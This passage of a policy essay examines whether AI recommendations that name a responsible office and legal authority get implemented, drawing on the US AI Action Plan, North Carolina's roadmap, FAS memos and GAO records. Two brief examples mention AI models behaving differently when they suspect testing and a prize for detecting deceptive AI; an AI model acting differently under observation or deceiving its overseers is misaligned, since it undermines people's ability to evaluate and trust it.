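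Some of the details missing from the US AI Action Plan were in other documents. The plan calls for new procurement guidelines so that the government buys large language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias, but it doesn't say who should write the guidelines. An executive order issued the same day directed agency leaders to buy only models that met principles of truth-seeking and neutrality. In *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and civil society groups, said the accompanying orders gave specific targets, actors and timelines for parts of the plan. But it still found the plan unclear about how agencies would implement many of the recommendations.

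For other actions, a firm legal basis would have to come from Congress. The plan calls for a lasting operation to run the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power and data, but it names neither an agency nor a law for this. The House Science Committee staff matched this action with the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would formally establish the resource. They also matched the plan's work on AI evaluations with a 2024 bill to authorize a center much like the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their briefing gives members of Congress much of the information about legal authority that the plan leaves out.

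Outside analysts have focused on the actors. CSET (2025), the Georgetown center behind the aviation study, built a tracker of the plan's key provisions. It has headings for who is responsible, who supports them and what type of action they should take, but not for the law they would use.

### State plans and academic research

North Carolina's AI roadmap, published in July 2026, goes further than the federal plan in assigning work. Each of its 25 recommendations has a primary owner and a completion date. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "implementation handoff" and distinguish it from "enforcement handoff", which means naming the later statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that will create a right or duty.

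The roadmap is patchier on enforcement. For child safety, privacy and fraud, it promises a package of proposals for the 2027 legislative session. For the state's own AI systems, Gaikwad and colleagues found no named law, budget line, rule or contract clause that would give an affected person a right. Someone denied a benefit in a decision made with the help of AI could still use the ordinary appeals process, but the roadmap creates no separate way to challenge the AI's part in the decision.

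Their test differs from the FAS rule, since an agency can have authority to act without giving anyone a right to complain. But the results are similar, because the plan also identifies the people responsible more reliably than the legal means. A member of the council that advised on the roadmap told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates".

Academic researchers may follow the rule less closely, judging by one small field. Tran, Liu and Nguyen (2026), in *The Policy Deficit in AI x Social-Emotional Learning Research*, reviewed 65 peer-reviewed studies of AI and the teaching of social and emotional skills. They found no policy implications in 47. Of the other 18, nine made a single policy claim, and few gave detailed advice to a particular actor. Tran and colleagues want researchers to specify who should act, what they should do, why, and when and where, but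 don't ask them to name the legal authority. Many of these studies were written for teachers and other researchers, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a memo for a federal agency. A review of such a narrow field is also weak evidence about academic work on AI safety or regulation.

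## Are recommendations written this way carried out, and what does the rule miss?

The government has adopted several ideas from Day One memos, though nobody has shown that naming an actor and a legal authority was the reason. The Federation of American Scientists' March 2024 article features most prominently the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research on the model of DARPA. Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling argued for it in an early memo. The agency depended on Congress, which had appropriated more than $2.5 billion for it by the time of the article.

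The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could act on Lauren Shum's memo on lead pollution from aviation fuel without a new law, because the Clean Air Act already let it decide whether aircraft emissions endanger public health. In October 2023, EPA found that lead emissions from small planes do. FAS claims only part of the credit, writing that groundwork laid "in part" by the memo "helped spur" the finding. That caution is right, because environmental groups had been asking EPA for such a finding since 2006. The finding obliged EPA to write emission standards but did not ban leaded fuel.

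Other results are harder to score. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organizations, teams set up to solve one scientific problem. Philanthropists paid for a network of them, and FAS says the idea also inspired several federal initiatives. Mark Lemley and Orly Lobel proposed ways to ban non-compete clauses, which stop employees from moving to a rival firm. FAS called their proposal partly implemented in March 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the Federal Trade Commission's national ban that August.

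After the first batch of memos, FAS ran 18 accelerators, its programs for developing ideas with their authors. The 183 participants produced 132 more memos and recommendations. FAS does not say how many of these were adopted, and its article gives no total for the investment or executive actions that followed, so readers can't tell whether ARPA-H is a typical result or the best of well over a hundred.

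Even a full count would not isolate the effect of the drafting rule. FAS chose the ideas, helped the authors improve them and promoted the results. Some authors also knew the government well. Stebbins had worked in President Obama's science office, and Ling had run an office at DARPA. There is no comparison group of similar ideas that FAS promoted without naming an actor or a law. Causation could also run the other way, because it is easier to name an office and a statute for an idea that officials are already close to adopting.

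FAS itself credits the project's success to policy entrepreneurs, who keep working on an idea until someone in government adopts it, and not just to the format. Renaissance Philanthropy likewise attributes ARPA-H to a small group that supplied technical assistance as well as papers.

### The AI Action Plan after a year

America's AI Action Plan offers a larger sample, which includes actions that agencies have not finished. The Wilson Center checked what agencies had publicly done by August 27, 2026. Of the 103 actions, agencies had completed a public output for seven and partly implemented 54, and work was in progress on nine. The Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence, but some of these may not be failures because agencies may have done the work in secret.

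Agencies did best on actions they could fulfill by issuing a document, and worse on those that depended on construction, appropriations, sustained coordination, or the agreement of companies and foreign governments.

| Area | What agencies had done | What was not yet publicly visible |
|---|---|---|
| Buying AI for government | Set up purchasing tools and negotiated access to commercial systems | Good evidence that agencies buy better as a result |
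| Data centers on federal land | Selected sites and begun negotiating a lease in South Carolina | A completed data center |
| Electric grid | Offered about $1.9 billion for transmission upgrades; ordered six grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users | New transmission capacity or faster connections |
| AI exports | Received 78 applications to the export program | A chosen export package with financing |
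| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Kept a 2024 framework for federally funded research | The stronger enforcement the plan requested |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has gone further than most. It has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. But the Wilson Center found no public evidence of how other agencies use these results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

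The need for funding was less of an obstacle when an agency already had some. For instance, the National Science Foundation is putting $380 million into a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely.

The Wilson Center did not compare actions that name an agency with actions that don't, so its totals cannot test the rule directly. Two cases suggest that naming an agency matters less than one might expect. The plan's four actions on the electric grid name no agency, yet the Energy Department and the federal energy regulator, whose responsibility for the grid is already well known in government, have both taken substantial steps. By contrast, the plan assigned the White House science office to set up a way for DNA synthesis companies to share information about suspicious customers, and the Wilson Center found no such arrangement. Two cases prove little, but naming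 the actor plausibly helps most where responsibility is unclear.

### When the duty is already law

Some AI tasks come with a legal authority because a statute or an executive order created them. In December 2022, researchers at Stanford HAI and Stanford's RegLab published a white paper on such tasks from the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two of President Trump's first-term executive orders. Using public records, they could verify the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 requirements. Stanford HAI describes the work in *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, and Gaikwad and colleagues cite the result.

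This is probably the best evidence against expecting too much from the rule. Binding documents assigned these tasks to agencies, yet there is no public evidence that most of the tasks were completed. As with the Action Plan, some of the work may have been done but not made public.

The early results for President Biden's 2023 order were much better. The White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 first-stage requirements, and Stanford HAI could confirm that 19 were complete or well under way. But the order contained 150 requirements, and the first ones due may have been the easiest. The order was later revoked, so we can't know whether agencies would have completed them all.

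A later Stanford HAI study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, examined agencies' plans for complying with federal AI policy. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 37 mentioned setting up an internal body to govern AI, and 25 said they were writing guidance on generative AI. Only 14 specified safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. The numbers fall as the task moves from creating a committee to changing how people use the technology, much as they do in the Wilson Center's audit.

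Two thirds of the agencies also reported barriers to using AI responsibly, most often a shortage of money, expertise or technical infrastructure. A recommendation can name the right office and statute even when the office has nobody who can do the work. Kalil's "willing and able" test would expose this problem, which the drafting rule alone would miss.

The problem also affects older technology and older duties. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that a federal watchdog found most major agencies do not meet a statutory requirement to review their IT portfolios. It also reports that the Small Business Administration has not consistently met the requirements for disclosing how it uses AI.

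### What GAO adds to a name

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a far better record. When it reported its results for fiscal 2026, agencies had implemented 78% of its past recommendations, just short of its 80% target. The figure ranged from 70% to 77% in the previous five years, according to GAO. The measure covers recommendations made five years earlier, according to a GAO letter quoted by NASA Watch, so it gives agencies much more time to act than the one-year audit of the Action Plan.

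GAO normally addresses a recommendation to a particular official. In September 2026, for example, it recommended that the Commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration develop procedures for staff who evaluate whether a drug is likely to be abused. Naming an official is only one part of the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026). Agencies can usually comment on the draft report. After publication, the head of the agency must send committees of Congress a written statement of what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO then tracks the recommendation in a public database. It cannot compel anyone to act, but Congress can hold a hearing or change the law.

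An outside author who publishes a memo has none of these advantages, so the 78% rate is a poor forecast for Day One memos. It is also weak evidence for the rule, since GAO has no comparison set of recommendations that name no responsible actor. It does show that officials carry out a large share of specific requests when auditors with access to the agency write them and Congress watches the replies. These include recommendations for better oversight and management of AI, which GAO (2026) reports agencies acted on.

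Even so, a personal letter to the right official does not always get recommendations carried out. GAO wrote to the head of NASA in 2026 about the recommendations it considered most important. NASA had implemented none of them since GAO's previous letter in August 2025.

### Does the rule favor small steps?

The rule appears to have no published critics, so a skeptic has to infer most of the case against it. Kalil does give a relevant warning, as do Gaikwad and colleagues.

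Writers who look first for existing authority may settle for whatever an agency can already do, though no source raises this objection to the rule directly. Someone who thinks the government should license the most capable AI models will find no agency with a clear power to do so, and might ask for a voluntary standard instead, which would make the memo easier to act on but less useful.

ARPA-H is a counterexample, because its advocates asked for a new agency and got one. The rule permits requests to Congress, and these can succeed. GAO (2026) reports that it has asked Congress to consider more than 1,150 matters since 2000 and that nearly 80% of them are closed. The share implemented is lower, because GAO also closes some matters on which Congress never acted.

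Actions within existing authority can also have large effects. Renaissance Philanthropy says a new rule from the immigration service led to a 30% increase in the use of O-1 visas, which are for people of extraordinary ability. An executive step can also prepare the way for a law. Jennifer Erickson and Greg Segal campaigned to reform the organ transplant system, using data showing that more than 28,000 organs went unrecovered each year. They first got a presidential directive on organ donation, attached to an order on kidney health. Congress later removed the legal provision that had in effect reserved the national transplant contract for one organization.

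The objection applies more to a habit than to the rule, but the habit is still a risk, especially for writers who want a quick success before a new administration loses interest. They can guard against it by deciding what would solve the problem before checking which parts of that solution an agency can carry out today.

Critics could also object that some valuable writing comes too early to name a responsible actor or a statute. For example, a researcher might discover that AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. That finding matters to officials even if she doesn't know which of them should respond. This is a good reason not to require every AI paper to name an office, but a weaker defense of a paper that ends with ten recommendations to "policymakers".

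### Does a precise memo look more proven than it is?

An official who sees the right office, the right statute and a plausible budget may assume that the author was equally careful about whether the idea works, but the rule doesn't guarantee that. In the opening example, the National Science Foundation plainly has the power to run a prize for detecting deceptive AI, but citing that power is not evidence that a prize would produce reliable detectors.

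Kalil acknowledges a version of this danger when he writes that people with a strong sense that they can change things may lack "epistemic humility", meaning that they push a solution without reasonable evidence that it will work, or don't foresee its side effects. He recommends James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about ambitious government schemes that failed. His warning is about confident reformers in general, not legal citations, but the problem could easily appear in a memo that reads like a finished order.

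He proposes that governments give modest sums to new ideas, medium-sized grants to evaluate promising ones, and large grants only to those that have passed rigorous evaluation and have benefits well above their costs. Under that approach, the foundation might first pay a few teams to test whether judges can score deception detectors fairly, and commit the full $10 million only if the judges can.

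Kalil also suggests that writers ask what evidence they have that action B by organization A would lead to result C. Renaissance Philanthropy's checklist adds questions about unintended consequences and how officials might game a measure of success. A writer can name an actor and a law without answering any of these questions, which are the harder part of Kalil's method.

### What if an outsider names the wrong office?

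Outsiders will sometimes name the wrong office, because agencies reorganize, powers move between bureaus, and public documents do not always show who decides. This objection also lacks a published source, but it will be familiar to anyone who has tried to find the right official in a large department.

A wrong name usually does less harm than no name, because a reader can correct it. Someone at the Commerce Department who receives a request meant for the Energy Department can forward it if the task is clear. The problem is more serious when an office accepts a job it is badly suited to do. A list of alternative hosts, like the one in the early warning memo, reduces that risk.

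One easy safeguard, which GAO uses, is to show the agency the draft before publishing it. The agency may disagree, and GAO generally prints the disagreement in its report. The agency may also point out a statute that prevents it from acting, in which case the request should go to Congress. An outside author has no right to an official reply, but a current or former employee of the agency can often spot the mistake in a short conversation.

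### An owner without enforcement

Naming the right owner may still change little for the people a recommendation is supposed to help. North Carolina's AI roadmap is stronger on owners and dates than on enforcement, so Gaikwad and colleagues advise policymakers to also "name the enforcing instrument" and say who can invoke it. Anyone proposing to regulate companies has to answer similar questions about compliance and consequences, but here the government has to comply.

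It matters who can invoke a duty. North Carolina's policy on responsible AI use requires agencies to notify people whom an AI system may affect, but says it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to give notice, its superiors can object, but the affected person cannot use the policy to demand it.

Such duties are also easy to remove, whereas only Congress could remove them from a statute. OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI told federal agencies to give people notice and a way to opt out. Its 2025 replacement dropped both requirements but kept inventories of AI systems, human oversight and appeals.

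North Carolina had practical reasons to start with weaker instruments. The governor's administration could order inventories and oversight teams on its own, but a right to sue would require the legislature. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, one of whom said that some commitments had to move slowly because they "would require too much effort and human capacity" from those responsible. Federal agencies reported the same shortage to OMB. Naming a budget line in a recommendation might fix this shortage, which naming a statute would not do.

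Gaikwad and colleagues also see a risk they call "legitimacy before protection". Legislators might conclude from inventories and a published roadmap that the state has AI under control before anyone affected by it can challenge a decision. They have not shown that this happens, and their interviews cover only one state, but the roadmap's dates provide a way to check. The state is due to create a channel for public feedback in December 2026, disclose its use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027 and report on its progress that June. If officials cite the roadmap at those points as a reason to wait, that would support the concern. If the feedback channel leads to an office with the power to fix mistakes, and the disclosure tells people how to appeal, the roadmap's first steps will look sensibly ordered.

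The advice fits best where a policy affects identifiable people, such as applicants for benefits. Nobody could sue the National Science Foundation for deciding not to run a prize. The closest thing to a way of enforcing that recommendation would be a provision in an appropriations act that sets aside the $10 million and uses the word "shall" to require the foundation to spend it on the contest.
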